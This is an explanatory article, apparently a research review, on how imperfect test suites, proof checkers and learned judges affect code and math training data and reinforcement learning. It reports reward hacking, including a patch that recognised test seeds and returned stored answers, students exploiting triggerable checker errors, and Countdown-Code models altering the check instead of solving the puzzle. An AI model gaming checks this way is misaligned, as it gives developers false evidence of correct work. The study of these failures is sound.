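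In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured false positives on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects. In each task, a coding agent receives a description of a problem in existing software and writes a patch, or code change, to fix it. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The rate rose to 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches. An earlier version of the audit gave 28.5%, the figure that *Checking the Checkers* repeats.

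These percentages measure how many tasks have tests with a gap that a model can find when it tries, not how many accepted patches are wrong in ordinary use. A patch that behaves differently from the reference also isn't always wrong. Only 8.2% of the tasks with the first model and 21.8% with the stronger one showed a difference on an input that the issue describes.

A second measurement is more useful for training data. Rajan ran 873 patches from a dataset that developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. Every patch had passed its tests, and none was identical to the reference fix. On an input described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of all the patches to be wrong. One of the patches judged wrong checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. The same procedure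 gave 5.4% for a second training set. The figures are approximate, because no person labeled any of the cases and using other models as reviewers gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5% for the first set. They still suggest that a typical accepted patch is much more trustworthy than the 57.8% figure implies.

### Correct programs that fail

More tests could close these gaps, but language models are unreliable at writing them. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the faulty patches, 61.9% of the tests rejected the reference fix. Tests in established benchmarks can have the same fault. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

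*Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, a paper by a team at the AI company Cohere, studies how model-written tests affect training data. Junior programming experts reviewed the tests for 300 Python solutions, 200 that had passed and 100 that had failed. They judged only 21% of the test suites both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. The junior experts then wrote their own tests, which two senior experts reviewed and extended.

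Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed the tests by the junior experts. To compare the verdicts overall, the team used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.77 between the junior and senior experts but only 0.07 between the model's tests and the experts'. Using only the model-written tests that the experts had found correct raised kappa only to 0.09, so missing test cases account for much of the disagreement. The 49% may overstate how many good solutions the filter discards, because the juniors' tests could also have missed errors. Even so, a rejection by the model's tests was weak evidence that a solution was wrong.

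### What stricter tests leave in the data

The Cohere team also trained student models to see how test design affects them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, solutions and tests, and the team filtered the solutions in different ways. The team trained each 7-billion-parameter student on 70,000 of the remaining examples plus a fixed set of other data, and averaged the results over three training runs and six coding benchmarks.

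Better tests improved the student's performance. In the simplest version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests from the problem alone. Showing it a candidate solution and the first set of tests, and asking it to test special cases, raised the student's pass@1 by 3 points. Showing it several solutions and asking for tests that at least one would fail added another point.

More tests of the same kind helped only up to a limit. Filtering with two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points, but with three or four it fell again. The stricter filters had removed a larger share of the difficult problems. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If each test wrongly rejects a correct solution with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, the solution passes k tests with probability

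$$(1-e)^k$$

Suppose each test wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions to easy problems and 30% of correct solutions to hard ones (the rates are invented). If the errors are independent, requiring a solution to pass four tests keeps 81% of the correct easy solutions and 24% of the correct hard ones. Each added test removes some wrong solutions, but it also shifts the dataset toward easier problems.

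Losing hard problems seems to hurt the student model. The team also varied the mix of problems directly. A student trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on 20% hard and 40% easy problems, even though the solutions had to pass only 60% of their tests.

This suggests tolerating a few failed tests. With the invented rates above, requiring three passes out of four would keep 65% of the correct hard solutions instead of 24%. In the team's experiments, thresholds of 60 to 80% generally produced better student models than requiring every test to pass. But the benefit depended on the tests. On LBPP, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by about a point with tests that targeted special cases but lowered it by half a point with the simplest tests, presumably because those were already accepting too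 many wrong programs.

The results apply to supervised fine-tuning, where a program that passes most of its tests is another training example. Luo and colleagues rejected partial credit for reinforcement learning because a model can learn to earn it without solving the problem.

There is still evidence that correctness matters. For 41,000 samples, the Cohere team compared a "formally correct" solution with a "formally incorrect" one to the same problem. The student trained on the correct solutions scored 3 points higher. This is better evidence than most filtering experiments provide, because both datasets kept the same hard problems. However, the "correct" solutions passed an average of 85% of their tests and the "incorrect" ones 5%, so the experiment compares programs that mostly work with programs that almost completely fail. It provides little evidence about the value of removing a program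 with one small bug. It also covers only problems for which the generator could write both kinds of solution, which leaves out many of the hardest.

### What a proof checker certifies

Unlike a set of unit tests, a formal proof covers every case, but somebody still has to write the statement it should prove. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks whether each proof establishes its formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel can't check whether the statement matches the problem its author had in mind.

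A translation into Lean can turn a true theorem into a false one if it overlooks Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Leaving out part of the question makes the formal statement easier to prove, and contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an AI system that solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the one he had intended.

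Automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks, including their various editions, produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could prove a defect. These numbers don't give an error rate, because many warnings are harmless and the editions share problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems.

Such errors can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 defective statements that were impossible to prove, and two theorem-proving models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where many original statements were too weak, correcting them lowered the models' scores. The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof appear to succeed without a proper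 kernel check, and at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

Careful human work reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed statements from 50 papers in this leading journal. AI audits then found translation mistakes for 11 of the papers. For another 7, the original paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed. Large-scale synthetic data would have to rely on models for the translation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct.

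## What wrong rewards do to the data and the student

A checker's error rates alone don't determine how clean the filtered data is, because a generator that writes more wrong solutions gives the checker more chances to accept one. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. Of all the solutions, a share p(1 − b) is correct and passes, while a share (1 − p)a is wrong and passes. The correct share of the data that remains is therefore

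$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

The table applies this formula to three checkers, assuming that each has the same error rates on easy and hard problems.

| Share of the generator's solutions that are correct | Kept data correct, a = 10%, b = 10% | Kept data correct, a = 10%, b = 50% | Kept data correct, a = 1%, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 36% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 5% | 48% |

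Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong solutions by (1 − b)/a, where a is the false positive rate and b is the false negative rate. For the first checker, this factor is 9. If the generator is right half the time, 90% of the solutions that pass the filter are correct, but if it is right once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% are. False positives matter much more than false negatives, since a checker that rejects half of all correct solutions mainly makes the dataset smaller.

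A checker's precision on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to its precision on harder ones. If 99% of accepted solutions are correct when the generator solves half the problems, only 50% are correct at the same error rates when it solves one in a hundred. An average over easy and hard problems can hide this drop. Suppose the first checker grades 1,000 solutions to easy problems, 90% of them correct, and 1,000 solutions to hard problems, 5% of them correct. Overall, 89% of the solutions it accepts are correct, but on the hard problems only 32% are.

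Extra attempts at hard problems, like those in KodCode, also give wrong solutions more chances to pass. If the generator is right 1% of the time, and the checker rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, sixteen attempts have a 13% chance of producing at least one correct solution that passes and an 81% chance of producing at least one wrong one that passes. *Shape of Thought* found that whether wrong solutions hurt a fine-tuned student depends on the kind of mistake.

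### Random errors weaken the learning signal

In reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict can push the student in the wrong direction. The effect is easiest to work out for random errors, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the solution is correct. A correct solution then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The overall average is a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which leaves

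$$\text{correct: } (1-b)-(a+Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } a-(a+Jp) = -Jp$$

With a perfect checker, these values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply both by J. If both error rates are 10%, J is 0.8, so both values lose a fifth of their size but keep their signs.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong solutions then becomes

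$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = a + Jp$$

The gap also shrinks most on hard problems. With the same 10% error rates, it falls from 2.0 to 1.6 on a problem the student solves half the time, and from 10.1 to 2.6 on one the student solves 1% of the time.

In the simplest model, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, the share of correct solutions changes during training at the rate

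$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the student improves, stands still or gets worse. As long as J is positive, the model predicts that errors change how fast the student learns and not where it ends up.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

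| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The results support the prediction about the sign of J. They don't establish that noisy training eventually catches up, because every noisy run was still behind when it stopped. A penalty for moving away from the reference model, like the one in Tülu 3, would prevent the student from catching up fully, because it balances the weakened reward at a lower accuracy and further training doesn't change that.

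At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and their different effects on the standard deviation, σ, may explain why. On a problem the student solves 10% of the time, J/σ is 1.76 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. On a problem it solves 90% of the time, these values are reversed. The students in this experiment never passed 21%, so they stayed mostly in the range where false positives do more harm. Under the same theory, false negatives should become the greater obstacle once a student is nearly always right.

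### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about how much error is tolerable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP's short Python tasks and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of solutions. Reversing a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the expected advantage is

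$$(1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$$

which is again the clean value times J, because both error rates equal f. Reversing up to 20% of groups cost less than one point, measured against a clean score of 89.0, and reversing 30% cost about two. The validation set had only 90 problems, though, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported even greater tolerance in math. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, its best MATH500 score was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Training failed at 50% flips, where J is zero.

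Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it on 12,769 problems with its own wrong answers as the answer keys, after removing any that turned out to be right. It scored 8.5 to 10% lower than when trained on correct keys, both on MATH500 and on competition problems, some of them newer than the model. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the original model when both had several attempts, so the wrong keys had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

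The kind of error explains part of the conflict. A random flip rewards different wrong answers from one attempt to the next, while a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. If the key to the dice problem said 7/12, the two miscounts would each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct solutions −0.58 each, the reverse of what a good checker gives. J would be −1 on that problem, even if the dataset average were high. Keys made from the student's own mistakes are especially bad, because the student already tends to give those answers. Lv and colleagues' flips also had little chance to recur, because the 150 training steps they report cover at most 19,200 of their 57,000 problems.

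But the two papers measured more similar losses than their titles suggest. Lv and colleagues found a loss of 3.8 points on MATH500 when they flipped 40% of rewards, and Zhu and Kang found a loss of a little over 3% with half the keys wrong. With 10% wrong, the average loss across five math benchmarks was 1.5%. The evidence for the word "destructive" comes mostly from the runs in which every key was wrong. Neither result is much reason to worry about math datasets like GSM8K, where audits found about 1% of keys wrong.

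The evidence that training tolerates wrong rewards also has a weakness. Lv and colleagues trained another model by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to", regardless of the answer. Its score rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then declined because the solutions grew too long to finish. Nearly all the improvement from accurate rewards was therefore possible without any information about correctness. Accurate rewards raised the best score by a further 5.6 points, while rewards with 40% flipped raised it by only 1.8. By this measure, the noise removed about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

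Tolerance of wrong rewards also does not carry over to other models and tasks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but that at 50%, Llama models got worse in the same subjects and Qwen models got worse on graph problems. Llama's training reward in math rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing the labels. *Mirage or Method?* likewise concludes that a model resists noisy rewards when it is already good at the task.

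How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Qwen3-8B's best score was 90.0 without noise, 89.1 when Plesner and colleagues reversed every result in 10% of groups, and 86.4 when they flipped the results of 10% of individual programs. Lv and colleagues had expected individual flips to do little harm. A likely reason for the difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight solutions in a group are correct, reversing every result leaves the rewards equal, and the student learns nothing from that group. Flipping only one result gives that correct solution an advantage of −2.65.

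### Errors the student can learn to trigger

All of this assumes fixed error rates. But many checkers misjudge solutions that share a recognizable feature, and training can make that feature more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such systematic errors with sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The exact answers are easy to compute, so the researchers could add a chosen error to a perfect checker and still track true accuracy. They trained a small Qwen model and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps without repeating a problem.

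| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common math format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
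| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed improvement, because the student could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo3 learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both kept improving.

Systematic false positives were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the checker soon accepted nearly everything the student wrote. When every solution in a group earns 1, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, and the student stops improving. The gain before that point may be smaller than it looks, since the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% with less random sampling.

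The collapse contradicts the simple theory. A checker that makes only false positives has J = 1 − a, which can't be negative, so the student should have improved. The theory treats all wrong solutions alike, but here one kind was always rewarded. At the start, an attempt to solve the problem was right about 20% of the time and earned 0.2 on average, while a solution containing "python" earned 1. The student learned to write something that looked like code and then state an arbitrary result. Solutions containing "Certainly" got the same reward, but a solution can open with that word and still do the arithmetic correctly.

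Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. For a trigger t, they take the solutions y that contain it and average the advantages $A^*(y)$ that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

A positive value means that solutions with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers then trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted anything containing the phrase. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

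| Phrase | Frequency before training (%) | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Wrongly rewarding common phrases that accompany bad solutions led to collapse. Rarer phrases of this kind tended to die out before the student could exploit them, and wrongly rewarding phrases that accompany good solutions led to a plateau. The student's habits therefore matter as much as the checker's flaw. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so wrongly rewarding that word did it no harm.

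The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the students did. When the researchers halved the tolerance by accepting errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, the checker made fewer mistakes but the students did worse. The one-sided errors seem to have pushed the students steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

With a perfect checker on every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the student usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The main pattern also appeared in OLMo3-32B, but the experiment used invented errors on a single arithmetic task.

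### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the corresponding experiment with errors that already existed. MBPP has about three tests per task, and its extended version adds roughly a hundred more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or only the added tests as the reward. Each reward was used in five runs of 400 steps, with everything else kept the same. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance, which is rare in this field.

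The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the student trained with the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests. The estimated upper limit of its lead was 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and found that about 48% were actually wrong.

The student earned rewards for programs with real bugs but didn't learn to write more of them. It wrote such programs at about the same rate in the first steps as later, and untrained models made the same mistakes. All 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were different, so training had no common feature to reinforce, unlike the single word that ruined Egashira and colleagues' students.

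Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce the most false rewards. A ranking based on sixteen programs per task from the untrained model had a correlation of 0.80 with the false rewards given during training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to find a shortcut that a larger one would, and 400 steps is a short run. The experiment is good evidence that weak tests can be harmless, but it doesn't show how long they stay harmless as students get stronger.

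### The pattern across 58 studies

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026, draws the same distinction. Its main finding is that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the student can find and reproduce the errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors the student can't trigger lower accuracy somewhat or very little, and false positives it can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

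The first part of that finding has important exceptions. El Mansouri and colleagues, whom the review cites, trained models for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The review also reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments with 30% of rewards flipped, when J was still 0.4. Even a delay can be a loss for developers, because their budgets are fixed.

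The kind of error also matters for repairs. Some methods use the checker's estimated error rates to correct the training update. These methods work on random errors, but Zhu and Kang found that such a correction didn't help with wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rates. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models.

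The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were math. On some benchmarks, Qwen improves under almost any reward, so a bad checker can look adequate. Several central results come from a single run. Estimates of how much error a much larger model would tolerate, or how quickly it would find a checker's weak points, are mostly guesses. The distinction between errors that students can and can't exploit seems likely to hold at larger scale because it follows from how the training works, but the tolerance figures don't have that support.

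### Cheating inherited from filtered data

A filter can also let through a shortcut that does no visible harm until later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Countdown puzzle so that the model edits program files. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can pass the check without solving it by altering the check or the puzzle. The training reward depends only on the check, but the researchers separately record whether the model solved the original puzzle.

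OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the filter were kept. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats. This was very clean data by the usual standard, but o4-mini tended to cheat when it couldn't find a solution, so the filter was weakest on the hard problems.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered data before reinforcement learning. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90% of attempts during reinforcement learning, and their ability to solve the puzzle honestly fell. Both rates were near zero when reinforcement learning began, so a test at that point would probably have missed the problem. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and the smaller models cheated much less often than the two Qwen models.

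In a second experiment, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5, 10 or 20% of them cheats. Three models of about 3 billion parameters each started cheating later with 5% cheats than with 10 or 20%, and two of them also had a lower final rate of cheating. The share of cheats therefore affected the outcome even when the size of the dataset was fixed.

Egashira and colleagues' results may explain this. A rare trigger often fades during reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on even a few examples can make it common enough to survive. This also makes it less reassuring that students in *FLAMES* and *Shape of Thought* learned from wrong solutions without much harm. Those experiments ended with fine-tuning, so no flawed check rewarded the bad examples afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* reports that filtering the data by whether the puzzle was really solved removed the inherited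 cheating. That was possible because Countdown solutions can be checked exactly with little compute, unlike solutions to most programming tasks.

### Repairing the labels

When the labels contain errors, developers can pay experts to correct them. Zhu and Kang tested this by training five models on both the original and corrected versions of the 600 BIRD database questions they had reviewed. Training on the original labels gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy. The errors were ordinary human mistakes, which makes the result more relevant to developers than the runs with deliberately wrong math keys.

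A later, larger project, *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026), audited 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and found that 52.1% of the reference queries were wrong. The team built an expert-verified training set. They also changed the reward, because the usual check accepts any query that returns the same result as the reference, and two queries can agree on one database by coincidence. For example, a query for customers in Paris, France, that checks only the city name will look correct if the database has no customers in Paris, Texas.

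The trained model, ReViSQL-K2.6, writes 16 queries per question and picks one that returns the most common result. On an expert-verified benchmark, it exceeded 92.96%, the human score on BIRD. It was also more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12 to 15% of their cost. The human score comes from the original BIRD questions, so the comparison with people is approximate. The team changed both the labels and the reward, so the smaller experiment with 600 questions is a better measure of the effect of correcting the labels.

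## How far an outcome reward model can stand in for the truth

A student can learn about as much from a learned judge as from unit tests or an answer key, according to results from CodeScaler and from the judges trained by Aggarwal and colleagues. But in both cases, the developers had trained the judge on solutions much like the ones it would score. Judges become less reliable when the generator changes, when they choose among many more candidates, or when a student trains against them for a long time.

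### Why an accurate judge can pick wrong solutions

Suppose a judge is nearly perfect, but one solution in every 1,000 contains a kind of mistake that it gives the highest possible score. This lowers the judge's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and an audit of 200 solutions would have an 82% chance of missing it. But best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring solution, so it will pick a wrong one if any of the N samples contains this mistake. The chance of that is 0.8% with 8 samples, 6% with 64 and 98% with 4,000.

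Reinforcement learning can do the same damage more gradually. It makes highly scored solutions more common, so a mistake that scores well can become frequent even if it was rare at the start.

Researchers measure the strength of this selection by how far it moves the output away from what the generator normally writes. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the same quantity that Tülu 3's training penalizes. Let u be the share of the generator's solutions that score below a given one. For ordinary samples, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the distribution of the best of N samples. In terms of u, selection makes a solution $N u^{N-1}$ times as common as before, so the distance is

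$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the distance is 1.2 nats for 8 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 5.0 for 400, the point at which accuracy began to fall in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments. The formula assumes that no two solutions have the same score. It gives the same distance for a good judge and a useless one because it depends only on the number of samples.

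In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this distance to study how a learned score comes apart from what it is supposed to measure, which they called overoptimization. They let a large reward model play the part of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they selected responses with a small model and scored them with the large one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score for best-of-N followed the curve

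$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the small model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Their responses were answers to general instructions, so α and β from that study say little about math or code.

Later work on math and code has found the same weakness, though the true score doesn't always fall. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared the share of problems that a generator solved at least once with the share solved by the sample a reward model scored highest. The reward model's share didn't always keep improving as the number of samples grew. For some problems, 1% or fewer of the samples were correct, so the reward model had to score one of those few above all the wrong ones.

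### What a small test can predict

The arithmetic is simplest for a judge that only accepts or rejects. In the setting of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a generator is right with probability p, and the judge accepts a correct solution with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The judge therefore accepts a share s = τp + f(1 − p) of all samples. If the developer draws N samples and picks one of the accepted ones at random, the chance of ending up with a correct solution is

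$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

The first factor is, as before, the share of filtered data that is correct, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything. The table assumes that the generator is right 10% of the time and that the imperfect judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Correct pick, perfect judge (%) | Correct pick, imperfect judge (%) |
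|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 34 | 27 |
| 16 | 81 | 48 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 50 |

The imperfect judge is nearly as useful as a perfect one with a few samples, but with many it levels off at 50%, and further sampling doesn't help.

A developer can estimate this ceiling with little compute. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired each of 12 solvers with each of 12 verifiers and let the solver try until the verifier accepted a solution, up to ten times. An estimate based on a single round of verification predicted the gains well, and more accurately for ten attempts than for three.

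The accuracy from picking the highest-scoring solution is harder to predict, because the score needed to win rises with the number of samples. The relevant theory uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct solutions the judge accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts at every threshold. Both shares shrink towards zero as the threshold rises. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Dorner and colleagues showed that the curve's behavior near zero false positives limits the accuracy a developer can reach, and that a developer can't predict this limit from measurements with little sampling.

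The reason is easy to see with numbers. If the very highest scores are λ times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones, then with enough samples the share of correct picks approaches

$$\frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p + 1 - p}$$

For a generator that is right 10% of the time, the limit is 92% if λ is 100 and 50% if λ is 9. For the judge with the blind spot, λ and the limit are both 0. These judges could have almost the same ROC curve everywhere except in the corner, and a small test contains hardly any solutions from there. A judge's record with eight samples per problem is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will do with thousands. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the loss depends on the generator's coverage, which is its chance of producing the right solutions at all.

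### Overlapping scores and unreliable thresholds

Real judges have larger flaws than one rare blind spot. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) plotted the scores that a process reward model gave to right and wrong solutions, multiplying the step scores to get one number per solution. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on OlympiadBench. The match was worst on DAPO-MATH, another set of difficult problems, where many correct solutions scored low. If the scores of right and wrong solutions overlap, no threshold can separate them.

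In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the errors that a threshold produces. For the two math reward models, they set aside a fifth of GSM8K's training problems, about 1,500, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. They then used a threshold to turn each model's scores into verdicts of 1 or 0. For code, they inserted bugs into programs.

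| Reward model | Task | Wrong solutions accepted (%) | Correct solutions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6 | 32.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS | 53.0 | 23.3 |

The 2.0% probably overstates AceMath's performance, because changing a number can leave a solution that contradicts itself, which is easier to notice than a student's own consistent mistake. The 39.2% may understate it. AceMath's Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across problems, so one threshold for all of GSM8K could reject many solutions that the model ranks correctly within their own problem.

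El Mansouri and colleagues used these rates to correct the reward. With a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b, a verdict r becomes

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1-a-b}$$

With AceMath's rates, an acceptance counts as 1.67 and a rejection as −0.03. If the errors are random, correct solutions now earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0. The researchers trained two small student models with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the models' accuracy on GSM8K.

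| Student | Reward model | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5 | 59.2 |

The correction helped every time, but all it does in this version of GRPO is scale up the advantages. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant a cancels out and every advantage is multiplied by 1/(1 − a − b), or 1.7 for AceMath. The judge still accepts and rejects the same solutions. Since training also penalized the students for moving away from their starting point, a weaker penalty might have worked just as well. On APPS, with the much less accurate code judge, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.1 points.

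The table also shows that the measured error rates are a poor predictor of how much a student learns. AceMath has the better rates overall, with a J of 0.59 compared with 0.46, yet both students learned less from it.

### Better generators make mistakes that are harder to spot

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's performance changes as the generator improves. They used 15 language models both as generators and as judges. The judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and had no answer key. They were prompted general-purpose models, so the exact figures may not apply to reward models trained for the task.

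When Qwen2.5-72B judged math solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones. When it judged solutions from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, it rejected only 17%. If half of each generator's solutions were correct and the judge accepted 95% of those (both numbers are invented), filtering would raise the share of correct solutions from 50% to 75% for the weak generator, but only to 53% for the strong one.

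Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong generator that misses a case tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong. This pattern appeared with nearly all the judges and also outside math.

Difficult problems cause the opposite error. In *Checking the Checkers*, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

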